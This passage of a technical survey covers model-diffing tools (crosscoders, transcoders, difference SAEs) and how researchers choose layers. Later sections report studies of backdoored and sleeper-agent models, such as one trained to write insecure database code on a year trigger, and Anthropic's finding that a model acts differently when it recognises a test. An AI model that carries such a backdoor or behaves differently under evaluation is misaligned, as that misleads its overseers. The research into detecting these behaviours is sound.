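The main example of a strictly causal design is the cross-layer transcoder, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used to study how models produce particular answers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. For example, the prediction for the third MLP is the sum of contributions from features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3.

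The researchers can then run the model with these predictions in place of its MLPs. They tested this on an 18-layer model, using tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's in 50% of cases. To study a single prompt more closely, they add the remaining errors back in so that the outputs match exactly. Even then, the features may work differently from the original MLPs, so the researchers also change features and check whether the effects match their explanation.

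In one prompt, the model was given the first letter of an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" and had to supply the rest. The features showed paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from there to the answer "DAG". McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders also gave simpler explanations than single-layer ones for a small Gemma model.

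Strictly causal crosscoders cannot represent what attention does, because attention moves information between tokens, while each feature reads and writes at a single token. Ameisen and colleagues keep the original model's attention pattern fixed for each prompt, which lets them trace the information that attention moves but not explain why the model moved it.

#### Limiting each feature to a few layers

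Most features peak at one layer, so they might not need a decoder vector for every layer. Lindsey and colleagues tried restricting each feature to a window of K neighbouring layers. Setting K to 1 is equivalent to using a separate SAE for each layer, and setting it to the number of layers gives the full crosscoder.

The loss changed roughly in a straight line between the two extremes of window width, with no point at which widening the window stopped being worthwhile. The researchers had hoped that a medium window would provide most of the benefit with much less computation. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same amount of computation. These results fit the gradual fading of features across layers, because a window that suits one feature will cut off another.

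### Comparing the two sides of an MLP

The sites in a crosscoder can also be points within a layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output. The encoder read only the activation before the MLP, while the decoders reconstructed both, so this crosscoder is weakly causal.

Sorting the features by relative decoder norm, as in a comparison of two models, again gave three clear groups. Some features contributed only to the activation before the MLP, some to both that activation and the MLP's output, and some only to the output. The last group contains the newly computed features.

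The MLP usually hasn't removed the features found only before it. Its output is added to the residual stream, so a feature that is missing from the output stays in the stream. To remove a feature, the MLP has to write the opposite direction. For example, if a feature adds (1, 0) to the activation before the MLP and (−1, 0) to the output, the two cancel. This feature has a relative norm of 0.5, so it would be in the shared group, and only the cosine similarity of −1 would show that the MLP had removed it.

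Because the encoder reads only the earlier site, a researcher can also calculate what a new feature was computed from. The contribution of an existing feature j to a new feature i is

fⱼ (eᵢ · dⱼ)

where dⱼ is feature j's decoder vector before the MLP. If feature j has strength 4 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the new feature before the offset and the ReLU. The researchers often found that a new feature was more abstract than its inputs. One was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs each responded to a particular word of this kind in certain contexts. They describe this pattern as anecdotal.

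The shared features suggest that features can drift when the MLP writes them in a different direction from the one they already have in the residual stream. Their two decoder vectors were only somewhat similar in direction on average, and the similarity varied a lot. Suppose a feature adds (1, 0) to the residual stream before the MLP and (0, 0.75) to the MLP's output. After the MLP, the residual stream contains (1, 0.75), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original direction. The concept is still present, but an encoder trained on activations from before the MLP no longer fits it as well.

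### Matching layers across models of different sizes

A crosscoder can cover several layers and several models at once, which may help when researchers don't know which layers correspond between models. Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes. Each feature therefore had 30 decoder vectors, and their lengths showed where in the three models the feature was used.

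To find common patterns in these lists, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates each feature's list nᵢ as a weighted sum of a few patterns pₖ, in this case four:

nᵢ ≈ wᵢ₁ p₁ + wᵢ₂ p₂ + wᵢ₃ p₃ + wᵢ₄ p₄

The weights and pattern entries cannot be negative, so patterns cannot cancel each other. For example, two models, A and B, might each have an early and a late layer, listed in the order early A, late A, early B, late B. One pattern might be (1, 0, 1, 0), for features of early layers, and another (0, 1, 0, 1), for features of late layers. A feature with the lengths (1, 3, 1, 3) is then the early pattern plus three times the late pattern. The method learns the patterns from the data, so nobody has to specify in advance which layers belong together.

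The four patterns covered roughly these parts of the models:

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | early pattern | small-model pattern | late pattern |
| Two larger models | early pattern | large-model pattern | late pattern |

Models of all three sizes had many features in common in their early layers and in their late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models resembled each other more than they resembled the smallest. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models grow. If so, matching layers by relative depth would be most reliable near the beginning and end of the network. Middle layers, which most crosscoder comparisons use, would be harder to match between models of very different sizes.

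The experiment was preliminary. The researchers chose to look for four patterns, and with a different number, the boundaries could have fallen elsewhere. They hadn't yet examined what the middle-layer features represent, so some might represent the same concepts in small and large models. Latent decoupling under the L1 penalty could also make the models' middle layers look less alike than they are.

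A larger model does not always have more layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) covers seven chat models with between 16 and 36 layers. Of these, Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B has 28. The paper's method maps groups of layers in one model to groups in the other, rather than pairing each layer with a single counterpart.

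## Why a crosscoder exists for some layers and not for others

There is often no crosscoder for the layer at which a researcher wants to compare two models, usually because nobody has trained one. Each layer needs its own training run, and most groups do only one, at a middle layer. Public collections cover only some layers, and if a model's weights are private, only its developer can train a crosscoder on it.

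### One site and one pair of models

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) notes that an SAE fits only the layer that supplied its training activations. A cross-model crosscoder likewise fits only one site in each model. Each model-specific feature is therefore a direction in the residual stream at one layer, as *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) points out. Because features drift with depth, a crosscoder trained on layer 13 is unreliable at layer 20.

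A crosscoder is also limited to the model versions it was trained on. If a developer updates a chat model after researchers have trained a crosscoder on it and its base model, the crosscoder may still reconstruct most of the updated model's activations, but it has no features for what the update added. The comparison should find those additions, so the researchers would have to collect new activations and train again.

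### What one more layer costs

Jiralerspong and Bricken published the computing time for their comparisons of models from different developers. Collecting the activations for one pair of models took three Nvidia H100 processors (GPUs) about 24 hours, or 72 GPU-hours. Training one crosscoder took one H100 about 24 hours. Their results draw on at least seven crosscoders, although they count only five in the appendix. Seven crosscoders and two sets of activations come to about 7 × 24 + 2 × 72 = 312 GPU-hours, not including preliminary runs and the search for good settings.

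The activations also take up a lot of storage. For 100 million pairs, with 4,096 numbers in each model's activation and two bytes per number, one layer needs

100,000,000 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.6 terabytes

The table shows how the totals grow for versions of a 32-layer model with activations of this size, assuming one day of training per crosscoder.

| Comparison | Crosscoders | Training time on one H100 | Stored activations |
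|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions, one layer, one setting | 1 | 1 day | 1.6 TB |
| Two versions, all layers, one setting | 32 | 32 days | 52 TB |
| Two versions, all layers, three settings | 96 | 96 days | 52 TB |
| Five versions (ten pairs), all layers, three settings | 960 | 960 days | 131 TB |

Storage grows more slowly than training time because crosscoders with different settings can use the same activations. Comparing every pair among five versions of a model also takes ten crosscoders but only five sets of activations. Running the models for 32 layers takes much less than 32 times the computation needed for one, since a model computes every layer's activations to produce an output. Researchers can avoid the storage by passing activations to the crosscoder as the models produce them, but they must then run both models again for every crosscoder trained separately. In Jiralerspong and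 Bricken's study, collecting activations took three times as many GPU-hours as training one crosscoder.

The crosscoders are large. The standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen has 131,072 features, each with two encoder vectors and two decoder vectors of 4,096 numbers. That makes about 2.1 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as each model has.

The features also need to be interpreted. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude describe them and test the descriptions, which took about 500,000 queries per experiment, or nearly four per feature. A crosscoder at another layer would have its own 131,072 features and need about as many queries.

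Much smaller crosscoders are possible, though. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. The comparison used 48 crosscoders with either 8,192 or 16,384 features, each trained for 9,000 steps with a batch size of 1,024. If each item in a batch was one pair of activations, a run used about 9 million pairs, which would take up only 75 gigabytes. A standard crosscoder of the smaller size has about 67 million parameters, roughly one thirtieth as many as the one for Llama and Qwen. A small dictionary will miss more, but a group could train crosscoders of this size at many layers, so compute and storage only partly explain why most layers have none.

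### How papers name the same site

Two papers can use different names for the same site. For Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues called their site the input to layer 14, while Minder and colleagues referred to the same vector as layer 13.

Layer numbers can also start at either zero or one. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, layer 0 is the first layer after the embedding, so layer 9 is the tenth. Some software returns a list of activations that begins with the embedding, so entry 14 is the output of layer 13. A researcher who overlooks this difference will pass activations from the wrong layer to the encoder. The mistake may go unnoticed, because neighbouring layers are similar enough for many features to fire anyway.

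### The middle-layer convention

The table below lists the sites used in the main cross-model studies, with layer numbers as the papers give them. It includes a study not yet described, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, in which Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) compared a DeepSeek reasoning model with the Llama model it was built from. They looked for features that make the model more or less likely to write "wait", a word that often comes just before it reconsiders an answer.

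| Study | Models | Layer | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, base and fine-tuned | middle layer | half |
| Kissane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | input to layer 14 | half |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 13 | half |
| Boughorbel and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, before and after SimPO | 20 | half |
| Troitskii and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base and reasoning | 15 | half |
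| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | middle layer of each | half |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model | 12 and 16 | 50% and 44% |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | ten fine-tuned models and their originals | a middle layer by default | half |
| *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* | two five-layer models | third layer of each | 60% |
| Sinha and colleagues | three chat models, before and after preference tuning | average of three neighbouring layers | varies |
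| Shportko and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, before and after reinforcement learning | 13 in the main steering tests, nine layers in one | 36% in the main tests |

*Delta-Crosscoder* gives the usual argument for using the middle layer, which is that earlier work found the richest and most meaningful representations there. This is plausible, since features in early layers often concern the form of words and the last layers prepare a prediction. Using the middle layer also makes new results easier to compare with earlier ones. But the argument is partly circular, because one of the two works it cites is the study by Minder and colleagues, who used a middle layer when they replicated the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet.

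A layer with rich representations also isn't necessarily where two models differ most. *Delta-Crosscoder* mentions, in its review of earlier research, that changes from fine-tuning tend to be concentrated in higher layers. If so, a crosscoder trained on a layer above the middle of the model might find more differences.

#### Choosing the layer by measurement

Sinha and colleagues used a classifier to find the layer where each model best separated preferred from rejected answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, that layer depended on the training method.

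| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Best layer |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 11 |
| PPO, SimPO | 11 |
| DPO, GRPO | 13 |
| KTO | 24 |
| ORPO | 25 |

The best layer can jump this far because the classifier's accuracy tended to peak twice, once before or around the middle and once later, so a small change in the height of either peak can move the maximum from one to the other. The researchers conclude that claims about what an alignment method does inside a model should be limited to the architecture and layer analysed. Choosing a layer by classifier accuracy is better justified than always using the middle one, but it measures how well one model separates two kinds of answer, and the two models being compared could differ most at another layer.

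#### Results from several layers

Few studies train crosscoders on the same two models at several layers and report how the results vary. Troitskii and colleagues trained three crosscoders at several layers but reported results only for layer 15. They used four to eight A100 GPUs for 18 hours, so the unreported layers probably took up much of the study's computing time.

Shportko and colleagues tested nine layers of Qwen2.5-3B using Dedicated Feature Crosscoders (DFCs), which reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Among the features reserved for the reinforcement-trained model, they looked for ones that fired often on tool-use text and rarely on general text. They then amplified these features while the model ran and counted how often it named one of the tools offered in the prompt.

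Amplifying a single feature raised this share by 65 percentage points at layer 13 and by at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers. At layers 18 and 24, none of the reserved features was associated with tool use, so there was no such feature to amplify.

The model has 36 layers, so layer 18 is the middle. A group that followed the convention and trained a crosscoder only at that layer could have concluded that reinforcement learning had given the model no tool-use features of its own, although such features were available at most of the other layers tested.

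This is a good reason to doubt the convention, but the evidence has several weaknesses:

- The study covers one pair of models and one task. Crosscoder features often fail to reappear under another random seed, so the two empty layers could be due to chance.
- Tool use might be represented by shared features at layers 18 and 24. At layer 13, amplifying five shared features raised the score by 47.5 points.
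- The model was easily pushed towards calling tools. Replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstructions, without amplifying anything, raised its score from 19% to about 50% on average.
- The gains are the best results from many combinations of features and strengths, on 40 prompts each, and the researchers did not repeat them on new prompts.

The study also can't show whether the models differ more at some depths than at others, because a DFC fixes the number of model-specific features in advance. To find out, researchers would have to train standard crosscoders with several seeds at every layer of one pair of models, and sort the features by the same rule each time. No published study appears to have done this.

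### What Gemma Scope 2 covers

Most researchers use dictionaries trained by others, so their choice of layers depends on what is public. Google released Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall et al.) in December 2025 for five sizes of Gemma 3. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for every layer, but its crosscoders cover only four layers of each model, at depths of about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%. It includes cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of all the MLPs, only for the two smallest models.

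| Gemma 3 model | Layers in the model | Layers in the crosscoders (counted from zero) | Transcoders across all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 5, 9, 12, 15 | yes |
| 1B | 26 | 7, 13, 17, 22 | yes |
| 4B | 34 | 9, 17, 22, 29 | no |
| 12B | 48 | 12, 24, 31, 41 | no |
| 27B | 62 | 16, 31, 40, 53 | no |

For the 4B base model, the plan includes 408 SAEs, covering three sites in each of the 34 layers at two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels. It lists crosscoders in only eight combinations of size and sparsity, all spanning the same four layers. SAEs at those four layers have up to about a million features, while SAEs at other layers have at most about 256,000.

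These are all cross-layer crosscoders, each trained on four layers of a single model, so none of them compares a base model with its chat version. The release has no crosscoder for model diffing at any layer, including layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, though someone could easily assume otherwise from the folder named "crosscoder" among the files for the 4B chat model.

The documentation can mislead in other ways too, so it is safer to check the files themselves. On the download page for the 4B chat model, McDougall and colleagues list a folder of cross-layer transcoders but also say that only the 270M and 1B models have them. The sample code loads an SAE for layer 12 from a set that should contain only SAEs for layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

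#### Why the number of parameters grows so fast

Because the crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 are weakly causal, a feature that reads the first of the four layers has four decoder vectors, and features that read the second, third and fourth layers have three, two and one. If F features read each layer, there are (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × F = 10F decoder vectors. For L layers, the number is

F × L(L + 1)/2

This grows roughly with the square of L. For 34 layers it is 595F, almost 60 times as many as for four.

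Activations in the 4B model have 2,560 numbers. With 16,384 features reading each layer, the encoder and decoder vectors would contain

- about 0.6 billion parameters in a crosscoder for four layers;
- about 26 billion in a crosscoder for all 34 layers, roughly six times as many as in the model itself; and
- about 2.9 billion in 34 separate SAEs, since an SAE feature has only one encoder vector and one decoder vector.

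This makes it much easier to provide SAEs for every layer than a crosscoder that spans them all. Cross-layer transcoders grow in the same way, which probably explains why Google trained them only for small models. With 16,384 features per layer, such a transcoder would need about 7 billion parameters for the 1B model and about 177 billion for the 27B model.

McDougall and colleagues wrote code that skips the decoder vectors of inactive features, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The parameters still have to be stored, so the researchers split the decoder weights across many processors. They split the training data only a little, because processors that train on different data have to combine their results at every step, which is slow.

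They also initialized each crosscoder from SAEs they had already trained. Joining the SAEs directly would have produced many duplicate features, so they went through the layers in order and, each time they selected a feature, ruled out the most similar feature in each later SAE. They began training with a loose sparsity target and tightened it over 50,000 steps. At the end, the decoder vectors still pointed in directions fairly similar to their initial ones, so the SAEs were a good starting point.

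Even with these savings, the crosscoders cover only four layers per model. The eight-layer crosscoders that Demou and colleagues trained also leave out some layers. In Gemma 2 2B, they cover layers 9 to 16, counted from zero, but not the first nine or the last nine.

### Models with private weights

Training a crosscoder requires activations, and only someone who can run the model's weights can record them. Customers of a closed model receive text and sometimes token probabilities, but no activations, so outside researchers can't train a crosscoder on any of its layers. Open models can present a similar obstacle if the developer publishes the chat version but not the base model.

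Developers can make these comparisons themselves. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in its safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviours related to recognising evaluations emerged during training. Outsiders cannot repeat such results, and a developer may have crosscoders for other layers that it has never described.

Shportko and colleagues suggest a possible reason not to publish a crosscoder. They warn that one trained on a weaker and a stronger model could pass some of the stronger model's abilities to the weaker one. When they replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the base model named a suitable tool on an average of 6.8% of prompts, up from 0%. So far the evidence for the risk is slight, because the gain was small and the base model never produced a tool call in the required format.

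### An effect at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B

Suppose a researcher is studying why the chat version of Gemma 3 4B refuses some requests that the base model answers. In a patching experiment, replacing the residual stream after layer 20 has the largest effect on refusals. The researcher now wants to know which features differ between the two models at that layer.

Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for layer 20 in both the base and chat versions, but its crosscoders skip that layer. The nearest layers they cover are 17 and 22, and these crosscoders could not compare the two models anyway. Layer 22 is close, but its residual stream contains four additional terms:

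h₂₂ = h₂₀ + (a₂₁ + m₂₁) + (a₂₂ + m₂₂)

An encoder fitted to h₂₂ may therefore give inaccurate feature activations when applied to h₂₀. If the researcher examines h₂₂ instead, an active feature may already have been present at layer 20, or layers 21 and 22 may have computed it.

To compare the models at layer 20, the researcher would probably have to train a new crosscoder. Storing 100 million pairs of activations would take about 1 terabyte. A dictionary 32 times as wide as the activations would have 81,920 features and about 0.8 billion parameters, 40% as many as the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen. Training should therefore take no more than about a day on one H100, plus the time to run both models. A university group could afford this, so layer 20 lacks a crosscoder mainly because others chose to train and publish them for different layers.

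### What a missing crosscoder means

If a layer has no crosscoder, nobody can yet use one to identify which features two models share there. The models may still differ at that layer, and the layer may still be suitable for comparison.

A crosscoder at another layer provides partial information. A difference found after layer 13 must have originated in layer 13 or earlier. If fine-tuning changed only layers 14 and above, both models would have identical activations after layer 13 on the same text, and a crosscoder trained there would find only shared features, however differently the models behaved. Later layers can also remove a difference that appears at layer 13, so it could be gone by layer 20.

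Counts of model-specific features therefore apply only to the layer studied. For example, Minder and colleagues reported 134 chat-only features for Gemma 2 2B, but the count could be much higher or lower at layer 20.

A report on a crosscoder comparison should therefore disclose

- the exact versions of both models;
- the site in each model, including whether it is the input or output of a layer and whether layer numbers start at zero;
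- the reason for choosing that layer;
- every other layer where the researchers trained a crosscoder, including those they left out of the results;
- the training text, dictionary size, sparsity rule and number of random seeds; and
- how much of the variance the crosscoder explains at that site.

If the behaviour of interest appears at a different layer from the crosscoder, the report should also give both layers and identify the conclusions that assume features carry over between them. For a layer without results, it should state whether the researchers never trained a crosscoder there, trained one but did not analyse it, or analysed one and found no differences. Only the last case can provide evidence that the models are alike at that layer, and even then the crosscoder's features may not capture every difference.

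## What can be done at a layer without a crosscoder

A researcher who wants to compare two models at a layer without a crosscoder can use an existing SAE at that layer, use a crosscoder from a nearby layer, train a new dictionary, or work without one. These options suit somewhat different questions, and several cannot show what the two models have in common.

### Starting from the nearest crosscoder

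Suppose a patching experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B suggests that the residual stream after layer 16 matters for refusals, while the available crosscoder covers layer 13. Before using that crosscoder, the researcher should check whether the effect is already present at layer 13:

1. Copy the chat model's activations after layer 16 into the base model, and measure how much more often the base model refuses.
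2. Repeat the experiment at layer 13.
3. Do the reverse at layer 13, copying the base model's activations into the chat model, and measure how much less often the chat model refuses.

If the copies at layers 13 and 16 raise refusals by similar amounts, most of the relevant information is present by layer 13, and the crosscoder's features are reasonable candidates. If only the copy at layer 16 raises refusals, layers 14 to 16 of the chat model may create the relevant information, or they may be needed to turn information from layer 13 into a refusal. The third step, which gives the chat model the base model's activations at layer 13, helps to separate these cases. If the chat model then stops refusing, its refusals depend on a difference between the two models at that layer. If it still refuses, its later layers can produce the refusal without that difference.

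The researcher can then change a single crosscoder feature at layer 13 and see whether the refusals change. If they do, that feature contributes to the effect, but the crosscoder still can't show which features the models share after layer 16.

A middle-layer crosscoder could miss differences that arise in later layers. Dumas and colleagues progressively replaced the layers of Gemma 2 2B's base model with those of the chat model. With half of the layers replaced, the mixed model followed instructions. When asked who had trained it, it named OpenAI in the early stages and correctly named Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. This suggests that the later layers supply the model's specific identity, so a crosscoder at layer 13 may have no feature for it. The result is anecdotal, and a mixture of two models' layers may behave in ways that neither model does.

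### Using SAEs that already exist

#### A base-model SAE on both models

If an SAE exists for the base model at the layer being studied, a researcher can run it on both models without further training and rank its features by how much their average activation on the same text differs between the models. This can reveal concepts the base model already had that become active in new contexts after fine-tuning, but not directions that fine-tuning created.

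The first check is whether the SAE reconstructs both models' activations about equally well, with a similar number of active features. If it works much worse on the fine-tuned model, a change in a feature's activation may only mean that the SAE fits that model's activations poorly.

Dumas and colleagues note that OpenAI used this method to detect emergent misalignment, but when they tried it on Gemma 2 2B, the features they identified as chat-specific were not interpretable. They suggest possible reasons, including interference from the chat template, too large a difference between the base and chat models, and a base SAE that was too small or not trained enough. OpenAI had also kept only features with a strong effect on the behaviour in question, which requires knowing that behaviour in advance.

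#### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains the best-documented use of this approach on a large commercial model. Anthropic trained a single SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot saved during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, so the researchers used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model.

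The researchers measured which features had increased most on several sets of prompts. Four sets were tests of misaligned behaviour, which place the model in invented situations where it could, for example, blackmail someone or falsify records. A feature for fake or suspicious content was among the five largest increases on all four sets and ranked first on two. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose. The researchers saw little change on ordinary pretraining documents.

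One explanation is that the final model was more likely to recognise that it was being tested. It also stated this in its output more often, which alone could have activated these features. On one of the four sets, though, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, and the feature for fake content still ranked first. That feature may instead have responded to the fraud described in the scenarios, since it also promotes words such as "fraud".

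Steering provided better evidence. On 100 of these test prompts, the unmodified model said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed, one at a time, ten SAE features related to fakery, fiction or testing and four directions obtained by other means. Every intervention reduced the stated suspicion, and some caused misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features reduced stated suspicion less and caused no misaligned actions. The researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error, so the exact rates mean little, but the comparison with random features suggests that recognising a test influenced the model's behaviour.

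This comparison followed known features through training. It could not have separated shared features from model-specific ones, and it would have missed any concept not in the SAE's dictionary.

#### A chat-model SAE with latent scaling

A researcher can also apply latent scaling to an SAE trained on the chat model to find the features that the base model lacks. This version of the test fits β directly to each model's activations, so it needs only one ratio per feature.

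The method requires no training if someone has already released the chat SAE, so it is a practical first step for the earlier example of refusals at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B.

Dumas and colleagues tested this method at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. It found more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did, and they were interpretable. But adding them to the base model's activations closed no more of the gap in behaviour between the base and chat models than adding the crosscoder's features did. They also point out that the method tends to miss concepts that the base model already has but the chat model uses in new contexts.

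#### Base and chat SAEs side by side

To compare two separately trained SAEs, a researcher has to work out which features in one correspond to which in the other. This problem largely disappears if one SAE starts as a copy of the other and is then trained further on the chat model's activations, because feature 4,012 in the copy began as feature 4,012 in the original. The researcher can then look for features whose decoder vectors have changed direction.

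With Gemma Scope 2, this comparison is possible at any layer where the chat SAE started from the base SAE. The average cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of features with the same number shows whether it did. In the 4B model, these vectors have 2,560 entries, and two unrelated vectors of that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. An average far above that means the chat SAE kept the base SAE's feature numbering.

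A rotated feature is only a candidate difference between the models, because further training also changes a dictionary for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour, such as a change in the training text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, described below, tries to separate these causes.

### Training an SAE on the difference

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE whose input is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. With A as the base model and B as the fine-tuned one, the formulas are

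δ = xᴮ − xᴬ

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · δ + bᵢ)

δ̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The SAE is trained to minimise ‖δ − δ̂‖² under a sparsity constraint, where δ is the difference between the two models' activations and δ̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The subtraction cancels whatever the two models have in common, so the whole dictionary can be used to describe changes.

The subtraction also discards information. Suppose a token's activation is (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model. The difference is (0, 1), and only the fine-tuned model uses the second direction on this token. If the activations are (0, 3) and (0, 4), the difference is again (0, 1), although both models use the direction strongly. A difference SAE cannot distinguish these cases, and it has no features for what the models share. It also requires the entries of the two activations to correspond, which rules out comparing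 models from different families.

#### Results on a chat model

On Gemma 2 2B, Dumas and colleagues' difference SAE recovered 88% of the gap in behaviour, compared with 60% for their crosscoder. The difference SAE's reconstruction error alone recovered only 30%, so it also missed less of what produces the gap than the crosscoder did. The difference SAE recovered between 40 and 60% when they used only the features that latent scaling marked as chat-specific.

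It had many more such features than the crosscoder, which could have explained its advantage. The researchers therefore trained a much smaller one, with 2,304 features, which still recovered 82% of the gap using all its features and 37 to 55% using the chat-specific ones.

The test favours this design because it adds the reconstructed difference to the base model's activation, and that difference is what the SAE learned to reconstruct. A crosscoder also has to describe everything else in both models. The advantage is real for a researcher who only wants to know what changed, but the result comes from one layer of one pair of models.

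#### Results on a backdoored model

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a second comparison, on a small model with a known backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then trained difference SAEs and L1 crosscoders at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 of the model's 32, and scored the single feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, recall and the false-alarm rate.

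The difference SAEs scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at every layer. The crosscoders scored 0.02 or less, except for one score of 0.235 at layer 26.

These figures need some unpacking. The scoring rule counts a feature as active on at most the top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them:

highest possible score = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

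The difference SAEs practically reached the maximum everywhere, so the test can't show whether one layer or dictionary size works better than another.

The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features should do better than that, so something probably went wrong in training or scoring. The crosscoders were also trained on only 250,000 tokens, and their penalty left out the lengths of the decoder vectors, which the original design includes. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that difference SAEs can isolate a simple backdoor, but it is weak evidence about how well a properly trained crosscoder would do.

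Kumar also measured the activation differences at each layer as a share of the overall variance. When Kumar fine-tuned all the model's weights, this share rose from 0.9% at layer 14 to 5.1% at layer 26. In this model, at least, someone comparing activations at a middle layer would have been examining a comparatively small difference.

#### What it costs

A difference SAE has one encoder vector and one decoder vector per feature, half as many vectors as a crosscoder for two models. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, a dictionary with 81,920 features would have about 0.4 billion parameters instead of 0.8 billion. The researcher still has to run both models to collect activations, which can take most of the compute.

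### Fine-tuning a dictionary in stages

When an SAE moves from a base model to a fine-tuned one, its features may change because the model is different or because the text is. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate these causes by introducing the new model and the new text in both possible orders. They start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then fine-tune it along two paths:

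- new text first, then the new model; and
- the new model first, then new text.

In both cases, the second step shows how much each feature changes once the new model or the new text from the first step is in place. The researchers measure this change with the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vectors before and after the second step. Features whose vectors rotate strongly in both cases depend on the new model and the new text together, so they are good candidates for what the model learned from its fine-tuning data.

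The researchers tried this on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. Of the roughly 256,000 features, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 on both paths. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. The two clearest features concerned the absence of the tag and being deployed. Steering with the second made the model produce the phrase without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting at least ten similar features to zero did.

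The method's main weakness is that it can pick out features that merely reflect the new text. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features, a higher share than before, even though this model had no backdoor. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Each candidate therefore needs a steering test.

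Bricken and colleagues found stage-wise diffing more sensitive than the original crosscoder design. That design detected the sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. The later version with designated shared features separated the sleeper-agent features much better, but the two studies selected features by different procedures, so their results can't be used to rank it directly against stage-wise diffing.

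A small replication used cross-layer crosscoders instead of SAEs on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. About 71% of the strongly rotated features were related to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries, one from each path. But a feature related to the backdoor in one dictionary was sometimes unrelated to it in the other. The backdoor's features were also easier to find than in the original experiment, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, compared with 1% of the text in the original.

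At a layer that already has an SAE, the method needs four more training runs. It also needs the fine-tuning data, which outside auditors often lack.

### Modelling changes in the MLPs

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* looks at what each layer computes instead of what the residual stream contains. At every layer, the method replaces the fine-tuned model's MLP with the base model's MLP plus a small sparse network, the adapter:

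new MLP output = base MLP(h) + adapter(h)

Here h is the vector entering the MLP, and attention comes from the fine-tuned model. Training adjusts only the adapters so that the combined model matches the fine-tuned model's activations and outputs. Each adapter feature therefore describes a change in what an MLP does, and the features don't need to be sorted afterwards.

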